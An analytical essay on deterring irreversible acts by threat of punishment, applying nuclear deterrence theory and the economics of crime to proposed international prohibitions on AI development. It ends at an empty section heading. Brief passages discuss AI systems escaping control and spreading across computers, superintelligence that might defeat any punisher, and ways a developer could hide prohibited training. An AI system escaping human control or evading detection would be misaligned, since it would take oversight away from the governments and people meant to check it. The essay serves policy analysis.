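# Deterring irreversible acts by punishment, from nuclear first use to breaches of AI prohibitions

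## Punishment, prevention and acts that cannot be undone

Deterrence is the use of a threat to keep someone from doing something they have not yet done. For example, a state may threaten to answer an invasion with war, and a legislature may set a prison term for fraud. Theorists distinguish deterrence from compellence, which uses threats or force to make someone stop or reverse something already under way. Most of the theory dates from the Cold War, when strategists asked how two states with nuclear weapons could keep each other from using them. Writers on artificial intelligence now draw on it because no response could undo some of the acts they want governments to prohibit, just as none could undo a nuclear attack.

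Detection that comes too late to stop an irreversible act may still help deter it. Suppose a developer secretly trains a prohibited AI model, and inspectors learn of it only after the developer has made copies. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that monitoring of this kind "provides information, not a warning". Nuclear first use, meaning the first nuclear strike in a conflict, is the extreme case, because everyone would know about the explosion almost at once but nothing could reverse the deaths. Most governments and strategists still believe that the threat of retaliation deters it. This belief was already prevalent in 1958, when the strategist Albert Wohlstetter cautioned in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that the requirements for deterrence were stringent.

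Retaliation cannot repair the harm, but the threat of it affects the decision made beforehand. A leader who expects to lose their own cities an hour after destroying someone else's has a reason not to start, even if the damage from the first strike could never be undone. Detection still matters, because the leader anticipates it when deciding whether to attack. How well deterrence works is harder to establish than the general confidence in it suggests. The absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 fits the theory, but no one can say which attacks the threat prevented.

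### Punishment and denial

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, names punishment and denial as the two classic approaches to deterrence. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to leave whoever commits an act worse off afterwards, even if the act succeeds. Deterrence by denial means making the act likely to fail. A prison sentence deters by punishment and a bank vault by denial. A government uses denial when it keeps advanced chips from a rival, and punishment when it threatens to cut off the rival's trade if the rival trains a prohibited AI model.

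Following the economist Thomas Schelling, Lonergan lists what a threat of punishment needs in order to work. The punisher has to communicate the threat clearly, and has to know what the other side values so that it can threaten those things. The other side has to believe that the punisher would carry out the threat, and that it will be spared if it complies, since a government that expects punishment either way has no reason to hold back.

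Denial avoids most of these difficulties, but the defender has to find the attempt in time. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well international inspectors could find hidden computing facilities. Satellites reliably detect those drawing more than 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, but may miss smaller ones. As developers learn to build the same model with less computing power, the search becomes intractable. Punishment can be based on later evidence, including the use or release of the model itself, so it is worth examining even for acts that everyone would rather prevent outright.

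### Irreversible harm and irreversible gain

An act can be irreversible because its victims cannot recover from the harm, or because nobody can take the gain back from the violator (the company, government, person or AI system that commits the act). When a court returns a stolen painting to its owner, it reverses both the harm and the gain. A court cannot bring a murder victim back to life, but it can often take away the murderer's gain, such as an inheritance.

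Like punishment for murder, retaliation for nuclear first use cannot undo the harm, but it can spoil the gain. The attacker may hope for territory or a disarmed rival, which would be worth little to a state whose own cities are in ruins. Irreversible harm makes a failure of deterrence far worse, because the punisher gets no chance to learn from a first offence, but it does not weaken the violator's reasons for fearing punishment.

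Threats of punishment are weaker when the violator's gain cannot be reversed, and trained AI models are a clear example. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a few are enough to run it. The weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, take up about one terabyte for the leading openly available models. Developers spread copies across many machines during training and save more as they go. If a government caught with a prohibited model said it had deleted every copy, its rivals could not reliably confirm this, even if it were true. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Anyone who wants to punish such a violator must therefore impose some other loss, large enough to outweigh a benefit that the violator may keep.

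### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, set out the standard version of the problem. He argued in a RAND Corporation research memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), that the risk of detection deters a violator only if the violator also fears consequences that outweigh the gain. He restated the argument in a January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes and summarises that article at length.

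The debate at the time was about a proposed ban on nuclear tests and the instruments that might detect a secret one. Iklé thought detection solved only half the problem, because a government that considers cheating also asks whether it can discourage the other side from reacting, get around the reaction, or absorb it. The Soviet Union, for example, later built an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk even though detection was likely. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) concluded in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* that it did so because it expected a response it could accept.

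Iklé divided the military responses into two kinds. A restorative measure puts the injured party back where it would have been without the agreement, for example by resuming tests after the other side has tested in secret. A punitive measure leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied. Iklé summed up the cheater's view of restoration alone as "heads you lose, tails we're even", and expected it to provide little deterrence.

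Suppose, for example, that a successful violation is worth 10 to the violator and compliance is worth 0, and that the injured party has an even chance of discovering the violation and restoring the balance. The violator then gets 10 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 5. If better inspection raises the chance of discovery to nine in ten, the average falls to 1, which is still more than compliance offers. Restoring the balance can make cheating less attractive, and this may be enough to deter it if cheating itself uses up resources, but otherwise the violator has nothing to lose by trying.

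The punitive measures Iklé had in mind were chiefly a change of policy. The injured states would conclude that the violator was hostile, abandon negotiated restraint and rearm. The violator would then have to weigh its short-term advantage against a long-term military reversal. To make this threat believable, Iklé wrote, states must show that they are ready for a "double sacrifice", accepting a heavier defence burden and the danger of a faster arms race.

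Restoration works by letting the injured party catch up. Even in the test-ban case it takes nothing away from the violator, who keeps whatever the tests taught, and sometimes the injured party cannot or should not catch up. This limit matters more for irreversible acts than for secret tests. Roberts points to the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. The United States gave up its biological arsenal in 1969 and would not rebuild it in response to Russian cheating. A country destroyed by a nuclear strike cannot be restored to its earlier position. If the world has prohibited an AI model because the model itself is dangerous, an injured state that builds its own to restore the balance doubles the danger. It may also be too late to catch up, if an early lead in AI turns out to be durable. In all these cases punitive measures are the only remaining response that could deter.

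Iklé doubted that states would carry out punishments. He thought economic and political sanctions would influence cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and would probably not be viable without military measures behind them. He also expected sanctions to fade, since the injured government would have other policies that seemed "more promising and important than countering an accomplished evasion", and foreign outrage would not last because "memory is so short". International organisations might help sustain the will to punish, but a violator could exploit their weaknesses. After forty years of treaties, and with Iraq and North Korea in mind, Roberts judged that the problem had hardly changed, although the context had changed fundamentally.

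Research on AI agreements has so far followed the pattern that Iklé criticised. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers ways of detecting violations but leaves out how to respond to them. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise discuss only technical mechanisms, not the institutions that would penalise a breach. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours international cooperation, says in terms close to Iklé's that violating an agreement must leave a party worse off than complying with it. It then notes that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement beyond the familiar baseline of severe economic sanctions.

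A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let its executive council order extra monitoring or restrictions, require a violator to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. Monitoring and the loss of hardware mainly make the next breach harder. For a model that already exists, deterrence would rest largely on sanctions, which the council could call for but not impose.

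### Proposed prohibitions on AI

Few binding prohibitions on AI exist, although the European Union's AI Act bans some uses. Campaigners, researchers and diplomats have proposed many more. The best-known list comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025, which asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. Its examples include bans on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, mass surveillance, the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, and developing systems that can copy or improve themselves without human authorisation. The campaign offers these as illustrations and does not endorse any particular red line. At a meeting in London in December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed a similar range. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*,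 their candidates included bans on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable or build more capable systems. They feared this could lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Governments have moved more slowly. On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres was still urging states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The same month, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans must stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

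Many of the proposed prohibitions concern conduct that a government could stop once it was discovered, such as running a surveillance system, even if some of the damage remained. Others concern acts that nobody could take back. Barnett rates five developments as "almost impossible" to reverse. Two are advances in technique: continued progress in algorithms, and new ways of building or running AI systems. The other three concern the models themselves: the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of one, and the release of a model able to operate and spread without human help. The harm and the gain do not always go together:

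| Act | Harm to others | Gain to the violator |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear first use | Irreversible | Retaliation can destroy its value |
| Secretly training a prohibited model | Still avoidable while the model is contained | Irreversible, since no one can verify deletion |
| Publishing the weights of a dangerous model | Irreversible once others have copies | Prestige or customers, which penalties can offset |
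| Losing control of an autonomous system | Possibly irreversible | None from the loss of control itself |
| Creating superintelligence | Possibly irreversible | Possibly irreversible, and perhaps enough to defeat any punisher |

Publishing model weights is closer to the nuclear case than it may appear. The publisher gives the model to everyone, including rivals, and so keeps no exclusive advantage that a fine or prosecution would have to outweigh.

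Loss of control fits the theory less well, because threats can deter only choices and no one chooses to lose control. Punishment could deter the earlier decision to build or run, without adequate safeguards, an AI system that might escape control, provided the developer believed the danger was real. Once such a system had spread across the world's computers, governments might be unable to stop it. Barnett cites a RAND report whose options included shutting down the global internet and setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude, and even these might fail.

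### Five conditions

A threat of punishment can be expected to prevent an irreversible act only if five conditions hold together.

1. The punisher can identify the violator. For AI this is harder than it sounds. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists as an open question how to tell whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame for a breach, and whether a company acted with its government's backing.
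2. A punisher survives the act with the means to punish. Nuclear states try to secure this with forces that can outlast a first strike.
3. The punisher has the will to carry out the threat afterwards, when punishment can no longer save the victims and will cost the punisher something too.
4. The violator stands to lose something it cares about. A company, a government and an AI system may value quite different things, and a penalty that frightens one may mean nothing to another.
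5. The gain is smaller than that loss. Lonergan doubts that this would hold for the most advanced AI. If states agree that a system would bring an enormous strategic advantage, she writes, there may be no effective deterrent against developing it.

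## How a would-be violator weighs the penalty against the gain

Anyone who considers a prohibited act has to compare a gain with a risk. The gain may be fairly sure, but the penalty comes only if someone catches them and carries out the threat. Economists therefore multiply the threatened loss by the chance that the violator will actually suffer it. The result is the expected penalty, and a threat deters an act when the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

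*p* × *L* > *G*

Punishment deters a violation when *pL* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of punishment, *L* is the loss it imposes and *G* is the gain from the violation. Suppose a company would make 100 million dollars from a violation, and regulators punish such violations one time in four. A penalty of 300 million would not deter the company, because the expected penalty is only 75 million. The penalty would have to exceed 400 million.

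The American economist Gary Becker gave this old idea its modern form in 1968. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of the original essay, a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than anything else they could do with their time and resources. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes to that person, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For an offence it is

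*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

where *Y* is everything the offender gets from the offence, *f* is the money equivalent of the punishment, and *U* measures how much a given sum is worth to them. If every dollar is worth the same to the offender, the expression reduces to *Y* − *pf*, and the simple condition above follows. On this view offenders have the same basic motives as other people but face different benefits and costs. Becker denied that the theory requires perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation".

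The offender compares the offence with the alternatives, so *G* is the gain over complying. Becker pointed out that higher incomes from legal work reduce crime for this reason. Governments could likewise make an AI prohibition easier to enforce by sharing the benefits of permitted AI with everyone who respects the prohibition. But a developer that expects its rivals to cheat may think it will fall behind if it complies, which makes a crossing (a breach of an agreed or declared prohibition on developing or using AI) more attractive.

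Iklé's objection to merely restoring the balance applies to the case where *L* only equals *G*. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, finds a similar weakness in fines that only take away a wrongdoer's profit. Suppose an act earns the wrongdoer 1,000 and causes harm of 1,000,000. If the court underestimates the profit and sets the fine at 950, the wrongdoer still gains 50, even when punishment is certain.

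### Why murder can be deterred

The condition has no term for harm to other people, so whether that harm is reversible does not directly affect the violator's calculation. Harm can affect it indirectly, because the violator may have a conscience or expect to suffer along with everyone else, and because legislatures usually set heavier penalties for worse harms. Sometimes harm counts as a gain, because hurting someone was the purpose.

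Murder is a familiar example of an irreversible act. Courts imprison the murderer months or years after the death, yet governments still expect the threat of prison to prevent some murders. Shavell reports that poisonings declined as toxicology improved. Poisoners then had more reason to fear discovery.

Although no compensation can make up for irreversible harm, a penalty can deter a murder without equalling the victim's loss, as long as it outweighs what the murderer hoped to gain. Becker saw "obvious merit" in the objection that no amount of money could make up for a murder or a rape. He treated it as one case of a wider rule that when the harm exceeds what the offender owns, fines are not enough and courts must add prison or some other punishment.

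In the standard economic model, the best fine equals the harm divided by the chance of punishment. *Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) traces this formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. If an act does harm of 100 and the state catches one offender in four, the fine should be 400. This deters people whose gain is smaller than the harm and lets the others go ahead. For a catastrophe that killed millions of people, the fine would be more than anyone could pay.

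A government that wants to stop an act altogether can base the penalty on the violator's gain instead of the harm. Suppose a company would make $1 billion by releasing a dangerous model, the expected harm is $100 billion, and the chance of punishment is one half. The standard formula, which divides the harm by the chance of punishment, gives a fine of $200 billion, but any penalty above $2 billion should deter the company. Very large harms therefore do not always require equally large penalties. Deterrence is difficult when the gain is also very large or the chance of punishment is very small.

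### The ceiling on penalties

A penalty cannot take more than the violator has. Shavell gives the example of a person with 5,000 dollars who would gain 100 from an offence and has a 1 percent chance of punishment. Even if the state took everything the person owned, the expected penalty would be only 50 dollars, so no fine could deter them unless the state raised the chance of punishment above 2 percent. The same is true of a company with few assets, whose owners can let it go bankrupt. A violation that disabled the punisher would be even harder to deter, because it would reduce the chance of punishment to zero.

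Prison allows a heavier penalty than fines alone, because people value their freedom as well as their money. Shavell argues that courts should use fines first, since a fine only transfers money while a prison costs the public a great deal to run. Prison is also limited as a penalty, because nobody can serve several lifetimes for killing several people, and courts cannot imprison a company.

If the gain exceeds even the greatest possible loss, no threat will work. Shavell imagines someone who would gain 200 from an act that does harm of 1,000, when the heaviest available punishment would be equivalent to a loss of only 100 for them. He argues that if the state knew this, it would do best not to punish this person, because punishment would add to society's losses without preventing anything. In practice, officials can rarely tell who is beyond deterrence, so they punish such people along with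 those whom the threat might have stopped. The argument also covers only deterrence, and a state may still want to lock someone up, or take away a company's computers, to prevent a second offence.

The ceiling on punishment creates another difficulty when a violator can choose between a bad act and a worse one. A kidnapper who already faces the maximum sentence has no further punishment to fear for killing the victim. A developer that would lose everything for secretly training a prohibited model would have nothing more to lose by releasing it. Penalties that rise with the harm give offenders a reason to stop at the lesser act, an effect economists call marginal deterrence. But if the state keeps the penalty for the lesser act low to leave room for a higher one, it may fail to deter the lesser act. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that police can also put more effort into catching those who commit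 the worse crime.

### Late penalties

A penalty that arrives late weighs less than the same penalty today. Economists call this discounting. If someone discounts the future at a yearly rate *r* and expects the penalty after *t* years, the condition becomes

*p* × *L* / (1 + *r*)^*t* > *G*

A would-be violator who discounts the future at 10 percent a year treats a loss of 100 ten years away as a loss of about 39 today. If the violator also has an even chance of escaping punishment, the expected penalty falls to about 19. The gain from a violation often comes at once, so a delay in punishment favors the violator.

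Nuclear retaliation could arrive within the hour, so a government considering first use would hardly discount it for delay. If a government secretly trained a prohibited AI model, its rivals might find out only years later and then take more time to agree on sanctions. The officials who approved the project might have left office by then.

Speed may matter less for some punishments. The criminologist Daniel Nagin notes in *Deterrence* (2017) that people always benefit from delaying a fine but might reasonably prefer to get an unpleasant punishment over with. Researchers have studied the speed of punishment much less than its certainty or severity, partly because speed is hard to measure.

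### Punishing the act before any harm occurs

Many dangerous acts cause harm only some of the time. The state can punish the act itself, or punish it only if it causes harm. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, uses a numerical example to show why this choice matters when people have limited assets.

A person can gain 50 from an act that has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, which exceeds the gain, so society would be better off if nobody did it. If the state punishes only when harm occurs, the penalty must be at least 500 to cancel out the gain, because 10 percent of 500 is 50. Someone with less than 500 in assets cannot pay that and will go ahead.

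Suppose the state punishes the act every time, whether or not it causes harm, and sets the penalty at the expected harm of 100. Anyone with assets of at least 50 would lose at least as much as the 50 they stood to gain. A person with exactly 50 could not pay the full penalty, but would lose all of it and break even.

The advantage of punishing the act rather than only the harm grows as the harm becomes rarer and more severe. Suppose a violator would gain 50 from an act with a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 10,000. Punishing only the harm would deter people with at least 5,000. If the act instead had a 0.1 percent chance of causing a loss of 100,000, the expected harm would be the same, but only people with at least 50,000 would be deterred. In both cases, punishing the act would deter anyone with at least 50. Punishing the act is therefore particularly useful against unlikely disasters,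 for which almost nobody could pay afterwards.

The example assumes that the state notices every prohibited act. If inspectors found only one in twenty, the penalty for the act would have to be 1,000, and violators would need twice the assets to pay it as they would if the state waited for the harm and always traced it. Whether the act or the harm is easier to detect varies. Polinsky and Shavell observe that inspectors may find it easier to check an oil ship's tanks than to discover a leak at sea, while police catch a driver who has caused an accident more easily than one who was only speeding.

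Courts punish attempted murder even when the shot misses. Shavell argues that this is partly because other threats deter weakly, since many criminals have little money and a good chance of escaping. Similarly, a developer would violate a prohibition on training certain AI models by training one, even if the model never hurt anyone, and governments could act while they were still able to.

### When prevention is better

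A penalty leaves the final choice to the would-be violator, but the state can sometimes take that choice away. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies legal methods by the stage at which the authorities step in. Shavell's later chapter sets out when they should prevent an act outright instead of threatening a sanction.

Prevention is attractive when sanctions would be ineffective, either because the authorities could not easily identify the violator or because the violator has too little to lose. If it would be hard to catch someone who polluted a reservoir, it is better to build a fence around it. If a firm with few assets could do great damage, a court order may work better than the threat of a fine.

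Prevention also requires the authorities to know enough about an act to judge it before they have seen any harm from it. If they know much less about its dangers than the people they regulate, they may do better to wait for evidence. If they know more, for example that an insecticide causes cancer, they have reason to step in early.

Cost also matters. Fencing a reservoir is cheaper than guarding it permanently, but putting a police officer in every car to stop bad driving would be far too expensive.

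For advanced AI, some of these conditions favor prevention and others weigh against it. The case for prevention is strong because the harm could far exceed any developer's assets and investigators might be unable to trace it. Governments can, for example, restrict access to large numbers of AI chips. But developers often know more about their models than officials do, and a government that acts early may prohibit the wrong things. Shavell calls much of his discussion of particular areas of law "frankly conjectural", and it concerns domestic law, where a state has police and courts. He also finds that the state often does well to combine methods, as when a hotel has to install sprinklers and its owner can still be sued after a fire.

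### Certainty and severity

If a would-be violator simply compares the gain with the expected penalty, the chance of punishment and its size are interchangeable, since doubling either one doubles the expected penalty. The cheapest policy would then be to catch very few offenders and punish them very harshly, as Becker recognised. But Cesare Beccaria had argued in the eighteenth century that the certainty of punishment deters better than its cruelty, and most of the evidence on crime since then supports him.

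Nagin's review refines Beccaria's claim. The evidence that certainty deters comes almost entirely from studies of the chance of arrest, which he concludes is a more effective deterrent than the severity of the punishment. Researchers know much less about whether making prison more certain after an arrest deters crime. In Minneapolis, a randomised experiment roughly doubled police patrols at high-crime places, and calls to the police about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent. When German forces arrested the entire Danish police in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on visible policing, rose less.

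Nagin relies on five studies of the severity of punishment that he finds convincing. In a randomised trial, people with unpaid court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent threat of jail, even for a short stay. California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison, had a moderate effect. Arrests were about 20 percent lower among people with two such convictions than among similar people with one, though the cost of the long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Two studies of young people who had just become old enough for the adult courts found no clear fall in offending, although one showed that young men noticed the greater risk of jail.

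Nagin concludes that lengthening a short sentence can deter, but that adding years to an already long one achieves little and possibly nothing. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which draws on an earlier review by Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "vastly more powerful" than the punishment. According to another of the institute's summaries, even draconian punishments are ineffective if criminals think they are unlikely to be caught. Tyler (2024) ranks likelihood first, speed second and severity last.

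Discounting explains part of this pattern. For someone who discounts the future at 10 percent a year, a 20-year sentence weighs only about 39 percent more than a 10-year one, whereas doubling the chance of a 10-year sentence doubles its weight. Becker's explanation was that offenders prefer risk, and so would choose a small chance of a heavy penalty over a large chance of a light one. People can also lose their job, reputation and friends after an arrest, however short the sentence. Offenders respond to the chance of punishment they perceive, and Shavell notes that authorities seldom publish the odds and that people often misjudge small probabilities.

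Studies of the death penalty are poor evidence on whether a more severe punishment deters an irreversible crime. The National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) reviewed more than three decades of American research. Some studies found that executions saved many lives, some that they increased homicide, and others that they had no effect. The report judged that none of the studies was informative about the death penalty's effect on homicide, because they ignored the other punishments that murderers faced and made implausible assumptions about how potential murderers saw the risk of execution. Only 15 percent of the people sentenced to death since 1976 had been executed, so even an expert would have struggled to calculate that risk.

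More recent research has looked at states that stopped executions. *Estimating the effect of death penalty moratoriums on homicide rates* (2022) compared Illinois, New Jersey, Washington and Pennsylvania with synthetic controls, which are weighted combinations of other states chosen to match each one's earlier record. Homicide fell slightly in all four after the moratorium, but no change was statistically significant. Heflin (2023), in *The Impact of Execution Moratoriums on Homicide Rates*, used the same method and also found no significant effect. With only four states, a small effect in either direction could have gone undetected.

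These studies compare the deterrent effect of execution with that of a long prison sentence. They do not compare punishing murder with leaving it unpunished, and the committee warned against using its conclusion as evidence for either side. The studies therefore give no reason to think that punishment cannot deter irreversible acts.

It is uncertain how far this applies to companies and governments, because most of the research concerns ordinary crime, which people often commit on impulse. A board or cabinet has lawyers and time to think, so it may give more weight to severe penalties, but it may also be better at hiding what it does. Until there is better evidence, governments should not assume that harsher penalties can make up for a low chance of discovering a violation.

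### When one violation is too many

Irreversibility matters much more to society than to the violator. Becker asked how many offences a society should permit, since police, courts and prisons all cost money. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best policy usually leaves some harmful acts undeterred. Suppose an offence does harm of 100 and offenders can lose at most 10,000. A 1 percent chance of losing 10,000 makes the expected penalty equal to the harm. If the state lowers the chance to 0.99 percent, the expected penalty falls to 99, and the only additional offenders are people who gain between 99 and 100. The net loss to society is less than 1 per additional offence, and the state saves money on enforcement.

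This reasoning suits harms that a society can survive repeatedly. Even murder is such a harm for a country as a whole, though not for the victims and their families. No government prevents every murder, and officials can study the failures and change the law. But if a single violation could kill millions of people or give someone permanent power over everyone else, no rate of violations is acceptable.

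Small risks also add up. Suppose ten actors are capable of a catastrophic violation, and each has a 1 percent chance of committing one in any given year despite deterrence. If these chances are independent across actors and years, the probability of at least one violation is about 10 percent in the first year and about 87 percent over 20 years (1 − 0.99^200).

The 1 percent is only an illustration, and real actors' choices are not independent. If all ten always made the same choice, the risk over 20 years would be about 18 percent. Rivalry could raise the risk again, because each actor has more reason to break the prohibition if it suspects that another is about to. The number of capable actors may also grow as training becomes cheaper.

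A government can reduce the accumulated risk by strengthening deterrence or by limiting how many actors can cross. Cutting the number of actors from ten to five lowers the risk over 20 years from 87 to about 63 percent, and halving each actor's yearly chance of crossing has almost exactly the same effect. To keep the risk below 10 percent with all ten actors, each one's yearly chance would have to be no more than about 1 in 1,900.

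## Finding out who did it

All of these calculations assume that punishment falls on whoever committed the violation, but the damage may not reveal who that was. If a nuclear bomb exploded on a ship in a harbour, the victim might not know which country to retaliate against. Attribution means establishing who committed an act with enough confidence to justify punishing them.

The punisher often has to convince others too, because sanctions achieve little if the violator can trade with everyone else. Iklé thought the public had to see the evidence of a violation as authoritative and impartial. Roberts describes how often American evidence failed this test. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and many allies concluded that they could not trust the United States to handle its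 evidence reliably. The Clinton administration later bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and could not persuade critics that anyone had made weapons there. Roberts adds that some governments may prefer arguing about the evidence to joining the punishment.

### The chance of punishing the innocent

Mistaken punishment is unjust, and it also weakens deterrence. Someone who may suffer the penalty even if they comply has less to lose by violating. If *p* is the chance of punishment for the guilty and *q* the chance for the innocent, a violator can expect *G* − *pL* and someone who complies can expect −*qL*. The threat deters when the first is smaller than the second:

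(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *G*

Suppose a government would face an 80 percent chance of punishment if it secretly trained a prohibited AI model and a 20 percent chance if it did not, and that punishment would mean a loss of 100. The effective penalty for training the model is 60, the difference between an expected loss of 80 and one of 20. If the model is worth 70 to the government, it will go ahead, because it can expect to lose 10 by violating (70 − 80) and 20 by complying.

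A punisher who accepts weaker evidence catches more of the guilty but also punishes more of the innocent. If the chance of punishing the guilty rose to 90 percent and the chance of punishing the innocent rose to 50 percent, the effective penalty would fall to 40. If the punisher instead demanded better evidence, and the chances became 70 and 5 percent, the effective penalty would rise to 65. Demanding too much evidence also weakens deterrence, because a punisher who never acts without a confession will rarely punish anyone.

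An innocent government's risk of being punished depends on how often others commit violations. If there were a 50 percent chance that someone else committed a violation, and a 40 percent chance that investigators then blamed the innocent government, its risk would be 20 percent. If the chance of a violation were only 5 percent, the risk would fall to 2 percent, even with equally poor investigators.

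Errors in identifying violations may do more damage to an AI prohibition than to nuclear deterrence. Governments may suspect a rival of a secret AI project that doesn't exist, whereas nobody is likely to retaliate for a nuclear explosion that didn't happen. Since no one can verify deletion, a government that deletes a prohibited model may also face the same sanctions as one that keeps a copy, so the threat of sanctions gives it little reason to delete.

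### Tracing a nuclear attack

Missiles are the easiest nuclear weapons to attribute. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a ballistic missile's engines soon after launch, and radar can then follow its path. If the missile came from land, the launch site usually identifies the attacker. A missile fired from a submarine in the open ocean is harder to trace, though only a few countries have submarines that can launch one. A bomb delivered by truck or cargo ship has no launch or flight path to detect.

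After a nuclear explosion, investigators would collect debris and measure its isotopes, forms of the same element with different atomic weights. The mixture can indicate which reactor, enrichment plant or mine produced the material, but only if investigators have samples or records to compare it with. Even a perfect match identifies only the producer, and the material may have been stolen. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) recommended that the United States develop the best forensic methods it could, but called it uncertain whether they would deter anonymous attacks.

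The political scientists Lieber and Press (2013) argue in *The Sham of All Fears* that the debate over attribution focuses too much on debris. They asked whether a state could give terrorists a nuclear bomb and remain anonymous. They reason that a leader would do this only to avoid retaliation, because one who did not fear it could attack directly.

There has never been a nuclear terrorist attack, so Lieber and Press used a decade of conventional attacks from the Global Terrorism Database and counted how often it listed the group responsible. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013), the database listed a group for 40 percent of attacks that killed fewer than five people and 73 percent of those that killed more than 100. For attacks that killed at least ten people in the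 United States or on the territory of a major ally, it listed a group for 36 of 37, or 97 percent.

Confessions can explain only some of these identifications. According to American University (2014), terrorists claimed responsibility for 12.4 percent of attacks between 1998 and 2011, and they sometimes claim attacks they did not commit. In the Belfer Center policy brief *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press credit phone intercepts, computer surveillance, informants, routine detective work and tips from allies. They expect an unprecedented effort to identify those responsible after a nuclear attack.

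The next step would be to identify the state behind the terrorists. Lieber and Press think this would be simple, because a government would entrust a nuclear weapon only to a group it knew well, and most terrorist groups have at most one or two state sponsors. Among the countries that sponsored terrorism, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

Critics mostly accept that a state would be foolish to give terrorists a bomb, but question how much of the danger this removes. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thinks terrorists are more likely to steal the material and build a bomb themselves. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, found the argument persuasive but noted that it assumes the supplier is a state, not an individual such as the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan. One reader asked whether a government could escape the worst retaliation by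 blaming a rogue part of its own security forces. Press replied that no leader who feared retaliation would stake the country on an enemy believing that excuse.

The 97 percent figure is based on only 37 cases, so it is less precise than it looks. The database records whom people held responsible, and they may have been wrong. The study provides an estimate of *p* in the formula but almost no information about *q*.

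Lieber and Press doubt that a victim would wait for certainty. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*, they ask whether Israel would spare Iran if Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran supports, attacked it with a bomb of uncertain origin. Israel probably would not, but an Iranian government that expected to be blamed anyway would have less to lose by supplying the bomb. It would also have more reason to stop Hezbollah from getting one elsewhere. A threat to punish countries for attacks with material stolen from them could encourage them to guard it better. A similar threat might persuade AI developers to protect their models.

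### Traces of a crossing in AI

A large training run is difficult to hide completely because it needs thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity, and people who know how to use them. Barnett points out that few researchers can advance the most capable models, so others might notice if a government recruited them into a secret programme. Inspectors could also interview researchers regularly about their work. Monitoring researchers would be less useful if AI systems took over the research.

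Chips leave a trail of sales and shipping records unless someone smuggles them. A developer could also spread a training run across many small sites, each legal by itself. Barnett suggests internet providers might spot the unusual traffic between the sites, though a skilled developer could disguise it. Governments would then have to rely on their intelligence agencies, and may not want to show allies how they obtained the evidence.

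| Crossing | Possible traces | What may remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Large secret training run | Chip purchases, electricity use, recruitment | What the developer trained |
| Training spread across small sites | Data traffic, informants | Whether the sites belong to one project |
| Running a stolen copy of a model | Records of the theft, the model's behaviour | Who has the copy |
| Publishing a model's weights | The files and the account that posted them | Who was behind the account |
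| Attack by AI agents | Logs kept by the victim and the developer | Who ran the agents, and on what instructions |

Stolen copies may be the hardest of these to attribute. A thief would need only a few chips to run the model, and these would hardly show up in electricity use or chip sales. If the model then caused harm, investigators who recognised it would look first at the developer, whose only fault might be poor security. A thief could even choose a rival's model so that the rival would be suspected.

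Secret training leaves few traces if the developer never uses the model in public. A government might keep the model for planning or weapons research, where outsiders would see only that its work had improved, which many other things could explain. Inspectors could ask to see the computer logs, but even an innocent government might refuse, particularly at a military site. Treating every refusal as proof of guilt would raise the chance of punishing the innocent.

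### The Hugging Face breach

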